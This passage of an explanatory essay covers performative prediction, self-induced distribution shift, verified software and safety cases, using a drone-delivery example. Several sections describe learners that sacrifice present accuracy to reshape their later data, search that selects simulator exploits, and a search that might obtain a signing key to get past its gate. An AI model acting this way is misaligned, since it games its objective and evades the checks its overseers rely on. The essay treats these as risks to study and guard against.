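Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, which makes this hard to minimise directly. The usual response is to retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

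θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

Suppose the drone company forecasts hourly orders from one neighbourhood and stations drones there to match. People would order 10 parcels an hour on average without any drones nearby. Each order in the forecast makes deliveries a little faster, which attracts ε further orders. If the forecast is θ, the average number of orders is therefore 10 + εθ, and retraining sets the next forecast to that number:

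| | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Never settles |

With ε = 0.5, a forecast of 20 produces 20 orders, and each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. With ε = 1.2, each retraining changes the forecast by 1.2 times as much as the last one did. The growth would end when the neighbourhood ran out of customers or the company ran out of drones, but the formula doesn't predict at what level.

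The general theorem uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes by one unit. The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss has. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. So if

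ε < γ/β,

the distance shrinks every time, and retraining converges to a single stable model. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition for the order forecasts is ε < 1. If the condition fails, some systems never settle, though others still may.

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the company sends every drone to a landing field if the model predicts that the field will be free, and sends them elsewhere if it predicts a crowd. Acting on either prediction makes it false, so repeated retraining would make the model alternate between the two forever.

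A stable model also may not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For one choice of parameters, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable model predicts 62.5%, and the coin lands heads 62.5% of the time. But a model that predicts 66.7% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2333 instead of 0.2344), even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. This is because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

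A stable forecast is accurate, but its stability doesn't show how much harm the system will cause. At 20 orders an hour, the company's forecast of orders is correct, but the crash rate it measured when there were 10 orders an hour may be badly out of date.

### Learners that profit from the shift

A learner that minimises its error might do so more easily by changing the world than by predicting it better. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see when this happens. In one, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other stopped varying on the next step. The learner could therefore reduce its later error by making a worse guess now.

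In the other test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. The researchers told the agent to consider only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended. *Population-based training* trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When it was added with large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance for future gains. The reward had not changed, but selection now favoured learners that had made their own later tasks easier. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed in three of five runs without this selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation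 and looked more profitable than it was.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

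The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the two small tests but didn't work in the news simulation.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on accuracy as a warning sign. It shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Someone who checks only whether the predictions were right could not tell that such a predictor had changed what it was predicting.

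The drone search also copies high scorers. In the simulator this is harmless in one respect, because a program can't alter the routes in its next test. But if the company began to score programs on real deliveries, a program that landed very noisily in small courtyards might drive away the customers who lived there. It would then have fewer difficult landings, and its score would rise. The search could select this program even if the program had no representation of customers.

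### Repairs and what they assume

*Reweighting* corrects old records for a new mix of conditions. Suppose 9,000 of the company's flights went to suburbs, with 9 crashes, and 1,000 went to the city centre, with 10 crashes. The overall crash rate was 0.19%. If half of all flights now go to the centre, the reweighted rate is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%.

This assumes that a flight to the centre is as risky as it used to be, and that the old records include every kind of flight that matters. Self-induced shift can easily break both assumptions. The extra flights may crowd the air over the centre. If customers start to order deliveries to balconies, the company will have no old balcony flights to reweight.

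*Adaptive conformal methods* need much weaker assumptions. Ordinary conformal prediction gave the company a circle around the landing target, provided that new landings were exchangeable with old ones. A simple adaptive method widens the circle's radius by 19 centimetres after each landing outside it and narrows the radius by 1 centimetre after each landing inside. If no drone ever misses the target by more than 5 metres, the radius can't grow much beyond 5 metres, so the widenings and narrowings must nearly balance. This requires about 19 landings inside for every one outside. Over 10,000 landings, the share outside will be within 0.3 percentage points of 5%, even if the drones' own behaviour caused the misses.

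However, the company must see where each drone landed before it sets the next circle. Like the ordinary method's guarantee, the adaptive method's holds only on average. Because the adaptive method relies on misses to adjust the circle, it suits minor errors, such as a parcel landing in a flower bed, but not accidents that must not happen even once.

*Anytime-valid* guarantees deal with another weakness of the usual limits, which assume that someone fixed the number of test flights in advance. If the company looks at its record every evening and stops when the record looks good, its limit will be too low too often. Let qᵢ be the probability that flight i crashes, given everything that happened before it, and let Sₙ be the number of crashes in n flights. Consider the quantity

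Mₙ = exp((q₁ + … + qₙ)/2) / 2^Sₙ.

It starts at 1. Each flight multiplies it by e^(q/2), and a crash also halves it, so the average multiplier is (1 − q/2)e^(q/2), which is never more than 1. By a result called Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it stays below 20, then for every n at once,

average crash risk so far ≤ (6.0 + 1.4Sₙ)/n.

After 10,000 flights without a crash, the limit is 6 in 10,000, twice what the rule of three gives. This higher limit holds even if the company stops whenever it likes, the flights aren't independent or equally risky, and the program changes every evening in response to earlier flights. But it applies only to the average risk of flights that have already happened.

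To say anything about tomorrow, the company needs a *limit on the rate of change*. Suppose it makes 1,000 flights a day without a crash and knows that the crash risk can't rise by more than 1 in 100,000 from one day to the next. It can combine the rule of three for the past k days with the most that the risk could have risen since then, which is (k + 1)/2 days' worth on average:

| Days of records | Limit on past average | Possible rise | Limit for tomorrow (per 100,000 flights) |
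|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5.5 | 35.5 |
| 24 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

Beyond about 24 days, additional records make the limit worse, because they describe conditions too far in the past.

Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, proves a general result of this kind. The expected gap between measured performance over T steps and performance on the next step is at most of the order of

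1/√T + C/T.

C is the total distance the data distribution moved, including both outside changes and those the learner caused. More data reduces the first term, but the second stays the same if the distribution keeps moving at the same speed. Zaichyk also proves that in some systems no analysis can remove the second term, and that changes of this size may be impossible to detect from the performance record.

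The company therefore can't infer the rate limit from its crash statistics alone, but it could enforce one by introducing new programs slowly. If it has good evidence that a new program crashes on at most 1 in 1,000 flights, and it moves only 1% of flights to that program each day, the average crash risk per flight rises by at most 1 in 100,000 per day. This calculation assumes that the new program doesn't make the other flights more dangerous.

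*Retesting* makes the fewest mathematical assumptions, and safety engineers already expect it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write that a safety case must include evidence that the system will operate safely throughout its life. They call for monitors that check whether the design assumptions still hold, and a plan for responding to their alarms. Retesting works if the tests are faster than the change and still measure the right thing. The second condition is becoming harder to meet for AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

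### A search that reads its own archive

Open-ended search is the hardest case for all of these methods. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of data. The drone company's language model may have the same weights in June as in March, but it will write different programs because the archive it reads has changed. The company could treat the archive as part of θ, but the archive may never return to an earlier state, in which case nobody could collect a second sample from the same D(θ).

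Nor can the company wait for the search to settle, because a search whose distribution of programs has stopped changing is no longer open-ended.

Reweighting fails when the search finds a new type of program, such as one that locates walls by the echo of its rotors, because no earlier program resembles it. The adaptive circle and the anytime-valid limit still work because neither requires the next program to resemble the last. However, the adaptive circle's guarantee holds only on average, and the anytime-valid limit describes only flights already made.

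The company can still forecast a few rounds ahead by forking the search, as Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for measuring how far copies drift apart. It could start 100 copies from tonight's archive, each with a different random seed, and run them for 50 rounds. If the real search continues by the same procedure, it is one more draw from the same distribution. If none of the 100 copies ends with a top program that flies within a metre of a wall, then by the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of all possible continuations would.

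This forecast takes 100 times as much computing as the search itself, and it is valid for only 50 rounds. It also assumes that everything affecting the search happens inside the simulator. Once reports from real deliveries enter the archive, the copies can no longer reproduce what the real search will read.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies now use AI models to help develop the next ones, so AI progress can change its own pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for about 11 weeks in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers analysed internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They ruled out faster growth in training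 compute as the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives their tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress Anthropic made in the following year. Even people who expected AI to help underestimated the effect. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

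A better curve would not necessarily have helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested each curve on data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Such a test can detect a past change in pace, but not a feedback loop that has yet to affect the data.

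The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

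The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for this extra computing power reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because experiments use a separate supply of computing power. But if the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction matters for forecasting mainly because a chip shortage or a regulation could stop the growth in computing power while AI assistance kept improving.

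Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why forecasters can't safely assume even a constant pace of progress. Researchers' labour is only one input to progress, so she estimates that AI must be speeding up their work perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace. As researchers use up the easier ideas, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it grows faster, progress accelerates further, and her simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

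### Forecasts that survive

These disagreements matter much less over short periods. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace. One forecaster assumes that it will stay there, and another that the pace will double smoothly every year. Their forecasts, in months of progress at the old pace, are:

| Time ahead | Constant pace | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 24 | 35 |
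| 2 years | 48 | 104 |

A developer could use either forecast to decide what to test next month. For a safety argument that has to last two years, she would need to know which forecaster was right, and she may not be able to tell from past data. The short-range forecast also assumes no abrupt change, such as a new training method or a law that limits computing power. Predictions of rapid progress could lead to such a law, which would help make them false.

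A forecast can also stay accurate if it accounts for its own effects. The drone company's forecast of 20 orders an hour is right because it includes the orders that the forecast attracts. To find such a forecast, the company has to either know how customers respond or keep retraining until the forecasts stop changing. Retraining works only if the feedback is weak enough.

When the feedback is too strong, the company can limit it. Suppose ε is 1.2 and the company accepts at most 15 orders an hour from the neighbourhood. Retraining from 0 now gives 10, then 15 every time after that. The company no longer has to predict its service's popularity to know how crowded the landing sites will be. It can measure the crash rate at 15 orders an hour before accepting that many, although children may still find new ways to tease the drones.

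## The assumptions under a guarantee, and discoveries that remove them

The cap of 15 orders an hour prevents crowding only if the ordering software enforces it. An engineer could prove that the software never accepts a sixteenth order within the hour, but her proof would be about a model of the software. If the model has one clock but the company runs two servers whose clocks disagree, each server might count a different hour, and together they could accept too many orders.

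A proof protects people only if each of these sets lies inside the next:

real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours ⊆ behaviours that meet the specification ⊆ acceptable behaviours.

The proof establishes the middle step, as long as the checker is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a false proof. The first step fails when something happens that the model doesn't allow, such as the disagreement between the clocks. The last step fails when the specification leaves out something people care about. For example, if the specification limits orders but not parcels, 15 customers ordering four parcels each could bring 60 drones to the neighbourhood.

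### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around these conditions, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that, in the world model, the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

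They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Like a safety filter, the verifier can check the AI's outputs even if no one understands the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
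|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

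A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which must at least calculate how much of the system's behaviour it hasn't covered yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how a guarantee can account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 12,000 in a 20-minute flight. With an ε of 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed probability of a safe flight is only about 89%, even though the proof is correct. Raising it to 99.999% would require an ε of about 1 in a billion.

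### The dispute over world models

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather that time went into working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also criticises an earlier proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, saying this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

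Other critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified its onboard landing software, but verification could rule out only certain bugs, not a defective transistor or a bad landing site. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. These critics expect verification to cover even less of the most worrying AI risks, because those involve human bodies and minds.

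Defenders reply that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. Engineers compute over-approximations of this kind for a drone's flight. "The wind stays below 15 metres per second" can be true even if nobody can predict a single gust. Defenders also support a narrower proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of the human body.

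The reply is convincing for hazards like these, but a sound model can still be too loose to prove anything. For example, a model of human psychology that allows every possible reaction to a message is sound, but it would make every message look dangerous. The defenders partly accept this point and say the approach is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though it doesn't make them easier to establish. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan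 it might receive.

### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to run advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

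ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the first change that November. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple had concluded that ordinary frontier models would soon be able to do most of this work. ARIA decided instead to expand its tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

The second change came in a new programme plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved £18 million from training AI models to the tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency had hoped developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. A gatekeeper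 offers little protection if people can use an equally capable AI without one.

World models are much easier to write for software than for an energy grid, since a processor's designers define what each instruction does. ARIA didn't say, however, that world models had turned out to be too hard. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they will have to audit carefully.

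### One guarantee, read closely

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company and its partner Theorem had produced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The work began from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the compiled programs meet them for every input of up to 64 megabytes.

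No amount of testing could do the same, because the number of such inputs has about 160 million digits. The proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the guarantee, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it:

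| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to use the library | 239 test programs across the 123 libraries | Other programs that call the library differently |
| Inputs | Under 64 megabytes | Larger files |
| Execution | A single thread, which does one thing at a time | Errors that arise when several threads share memory |
| Machine | Compiled code for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux | Code compiled for other processors, and hardware faults |
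| Result | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Wrong answers that none of the internal checks detect |

Suppose the drone company uses one of these libraries to read maps, but the drone's computer has a different type of processor. The company's compiled copy is then a different program, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof is still good evidence, because it removed bugs from source code that both versions share. To prove a theorem about her own copy, the engineer would need a model of the drone's processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers, which is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

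A specification can also guarantee less than it seems to. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. This theorem would also be true of a program that copied every file without compressing it.

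A Claude agent ran about 106 million tests on lean-zip and found no memory errors in the verified code. However, it crashed the program with a 156-byte file that listed a false, enormous size for its contents. Nobody had verified the part of the program that reads this size. The same file exposed a bug in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size, which made the sum too large for a 64-bit number, so it wrapped round to about 23. The program could then write far more data than would fit in the space it had reserved.

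Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification, model and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. A company that buys verified software should therefore check what the theorem states, and under which assumptions, before it considers the length of the proof.

### Checkers under attack

AI is also finding faults in checkers. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small programs supplied by users, but only after a component called the eBPF verifier accepts them as safe. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a search for bugs that break a program's implicit rules without necessarily making it crash. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that Claude found more than a hundred ways the verifier was unsound. In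 one, present since 2020, the verifier applied a rule about memory addresses to a comparison that examined only 32 bits, so it accepted programs that could give an ordinary user more control over the computer.

Claude also found several dozen errors in the Rust compiler's type checking. One allowed a program to use memory it had already released, which Rust is supposed to prevent. So if the drone company's search produces programs in Rust, a successful compilation is slightly weaker evidence of memory safety than it seemed.

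The same research shows that AI models have quickly become better at finding such faults. Without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of 21 known logic bugs, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models remember some of the old bugs, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Still, a checker that was safe in practice because nobody could find its faults may become unsafe even if its code doesn't change.

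### Guarantees that rest on a problem being hard

Some guarantees explicitly assume that nobody can do a particular thing. Suppose each drone accepts a new control program only if it carries the company's digital signature. Cryptographers usually support such a scheme with a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could forge a signature quickly could also solve some mathematical problem quickly. Forgery is hard if the problem is hard, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The evidence is mostly that many clever people have tried to solve them quickly and failed.

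The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was a famous assumption about how hard it is to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find out whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, better methods could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor, so every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0.

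In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). As the title indicates, the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

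Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then problem X is hard". They remain correct, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer give any reason to think that X is hard, though it may be hard for another reason. The refutation does not make 3-SAT easy either. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would also violate the hypothesis, but with a million variables it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

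An attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 came closer to systems in use. It targets problems on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards for encryption and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems being hard even for quantum computers. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on specially structured lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

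The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to continue moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Three other papers that Anthropic released at the same time support the security of some lattice systems, so discoveries can also strengthen assumptions. If the drone company signs its programs with ML-DSA, it doesn't need to stop flying, but it should have a replacement signature scheme ready.

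### Why a search finds the gap

A discovery system is unusually likely to find cases where an assumption fails, partly because it selects for high scores. Suppose the company's simulator has a flaw that gives a drone lift that a real drone wouldn't get when it skims over water. Only one program in 10,000 exploits the flaw, but any program that does gets the top score. After 20,000 programs, there is an 86% chance that the top-scoring one, which the company loads, exploits the flaw and would make real drones fall into the river.

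Specifications have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. A specification that is good enough for an ordinary program may therefore be too loose for one selected by a long search.

Novelty makes the problem worse because people write down the assumptions that matter for the designs they know. An engineer who has seen only drones that find walls by camera may never think to write that buildings don't absorb sound, although a program that navigates by echo depends on that assumption.

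The record of failure on hard problems comes from human attempts, so using it to predict what an AI will do is like using test flights from June to set a limit for January. Decades of failed attempts are good evidence that people won't solve a problem next year, but weaker evidence about an AI that tries different methods or works on thousands of problems at once.

Some assumptions are more likely than others to be overturned by a discovery. A search is very unlikely to find a way around the conservation of energy, so the limit on how far a drone can fly on one battery is fairly safe. It is more likely to find a way to forge the company's signature or an exploitable flaw in the simulator, so guarantees that assume these don't exist are less safe.

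### Bounds under several world models

If the company isn't sure which world model is right, it can base its decisions on several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounds on harm for this situation. In a simplified version, the company lists possible models and gives each a starting probability. It updates these probabilities as data arrive, and discards a model only when its probability falls below 5% of its starting value. The bound on harm is the highest risk that any remaining model predicts.

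Suppose the company has three models of the wind around a group of towers:

| Wind model | Crash risk per flight | Starting probability | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 98% | 98.99% |
| Gusty | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Severe | 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

After one month, the bound on the risk is 1 in 10, because the severe model is discarded only when its probability falls below 0.05%, and it hasn't yet. The average risk across the models is only about 1 in 7,800, but the company should still keep its drones away from the towers and collect wind data in some safer way. After two months, the severe model's probability has fallen below the limit, and the bound drops to 1 in 1,000.

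If one of the models is correct, the company has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding it. This is because one divided by the correct model's probability never rises on average as data arrive. Ville's inequality, which also gave the anytime-valid limit on crash risk, therefore implies that this quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The observations don't have to be independent.

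The guarantee no longer holds if the correct model isn't on the list. The company could add more models, but with a long enough list, some surviving model will probably predict disaster for almost anything the company does. Updating the probabilities exactly is impractical for rich families of models, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating the probabilities with neural networks, which introduces another error that someone has to bound.

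### Monitoring the assumptions

A company can also check whether its assumptions still hold. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check the world model's assumptions during operation and a backup system that takes over when an assumption fails. The backup has a simpler specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Suppose the proof that a drone stops before a wall assumes braking of at least 5 m/s². The drone can measure its braking on every flight, and raise an alarm and ground itself if the figure falls below 5.5. If wear reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s² per flight, the company has about five flights' warning before the proof stops applying. An alarm set at exactly 5 might come only when the drone was already too close to a wall. Neither alarm can protect the drone if its brakes fail suddenly, so it would need another way to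 stop, such as a parachute.

No sensor on the drone can detect that someone has found a fast way to forge signatures, so the company has to follow the research and be able to change its signature scheme quickly. Meanwhile, it could require every program to carry two signatures based on different mathematical problems, so that a forger would have to break both. This helps less if the same advance in AI solves both problems in the same month.

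Replacing a broken scheme protects only what the company does afterwards. The company can reject forged programs from the day it switches. But if a burglar has already copied the encrypted records of which households receive parcels, he can keep them until someone discovers how to read them.

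## A worked safety argument for a program-search system

Suppose a drone delivery company wants to load the top-scoring program from tonight's search and make 5,000 deliveries with it tomorrow, although nobody predicted what the program would look like. The company considers four hazards: collisions, malicious or faulty code, late deliveries, and the loss of its checks when the search revises its own code. No single guarantee covers all four, so the company has to combine several. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, so the company also decides beforehand when it will withdraw each claim in its safety case.

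| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | The company withdraws the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Invariant: the drone always has room to stop before the nearest obstacle ahead | A proof of the braking rule, and tests of the filter that enforces it | The brakes deliver 5 m/s², the sensor detects every obstacle in time, and obstacles stand still | A drone measures braking below 5.5 m/s² or hits something |
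| Malicious or faulty code | Inherited property: no program can open a network connection or bypass the filter | A restricted language whose construction rules preserve the property, and a checker that rejects everything else | The checker, compiler and runtime are correct | Someone finds a relevant bug in any of them |
| Late delivery | Statistical forecast: at most 3 in 10,000 deliveries are over an hour late, with 95% confidence | 10,000 simulated flights of tonight's program, none of them late | The simulated weather and orders resemble tomorrow's | Three of the first 1,000 deliveries are late |
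| Loss of checks | Invariant: every program on a drone has passed the current gate | The gate runs on its own computer and signs what it accepts, and drones reject unsigned programs | The search can't obtain the signing key, and engineers keep the gate's tests up to date | A drone reports a program that is missing from the gate's log |

Three of these claims depend on one another. The filter can enforce the braking rule only if a program has no other way to control the motors, which the checker establishes. The checker protects a drone only if every program on the drone has passed it, which the gate establishes. So if the search obtained the signing key, the company would have to withdraw the collision claim too, even though the braking proof would still be correct.

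The assumption about the sensor is demanding. At 12 metres per second, the braking rule requires 16.85 metres of clear space. If the sensor's readings can be wrong by 0.5 metres, it has to detect every obstacle, including thin cables, before the obstacle is closer than 17.35 metres.

The company chose three late deliveries in 1,000 as its limit because that would rarely happen if the forecast were right. If delays were independent and occurred at a rate of 3 in 10,000, three or more of the 1,000 deliveries would be late about 0.4% of the time.

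### Adding up the risks

To combine the risks, the company can add them up, as with the error budget for its tests. This sum, called the *union bound*, is an upper limit whether or not the risks are independent. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from any real drone:

- a brake or sensor fault that breaks the collision claim: 10⁻⁶ per flight
- a harmful program that gets past the checker or the gate: 10⁻⁷ per flight
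- a late delivery: at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, the limit from 10,000 clean flights.

The probability that something goes wrong on a flight is then at most

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ + 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.011 × 10⁻⁴.

Late deliveries account for 99.6% of this total. Making the brakes and sensors ten times as reliable would reduce the total by only 0.3%, but it would prevent most of the dangerous events. In a million flights, the company should expect up to 300 late parcels and about one dangerous event.

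The total can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the checker is 1,000 times less reliable than the company thinks, so that a harmful program runs on 10⁻⁴ of flights. The total rises by only a third, but the risk of a dangerous event rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about 92 times as high. The company should therefore add up the risks separately for each level of severity.

If the company had only the statistical evidence about collisions, it couldn't rule out a rate of 300 collisions per million flights. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European aviation regulator EASA, sets a target for drones of fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. If each flight takes 20 minutes, 1.1 dangerous events per million flights are 3.3 per million hours. The company would meet the target if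 these events killed fewer than 0.3 people each on average. With 300 collisions per million flights, or 900 per million hours, it would meet the target only if fewer than one person died for every 900 collisions.

Aviation rules allow frequent failures only when the consequences are small. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft, which allow a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one at most once in a billion. The company's statistical limit is 9 in 10,000 flight hours, which is just low enough for a minor failure. A forecast based on 10,000 flights should therefore cover only low-severity hazards, such as late parcels.

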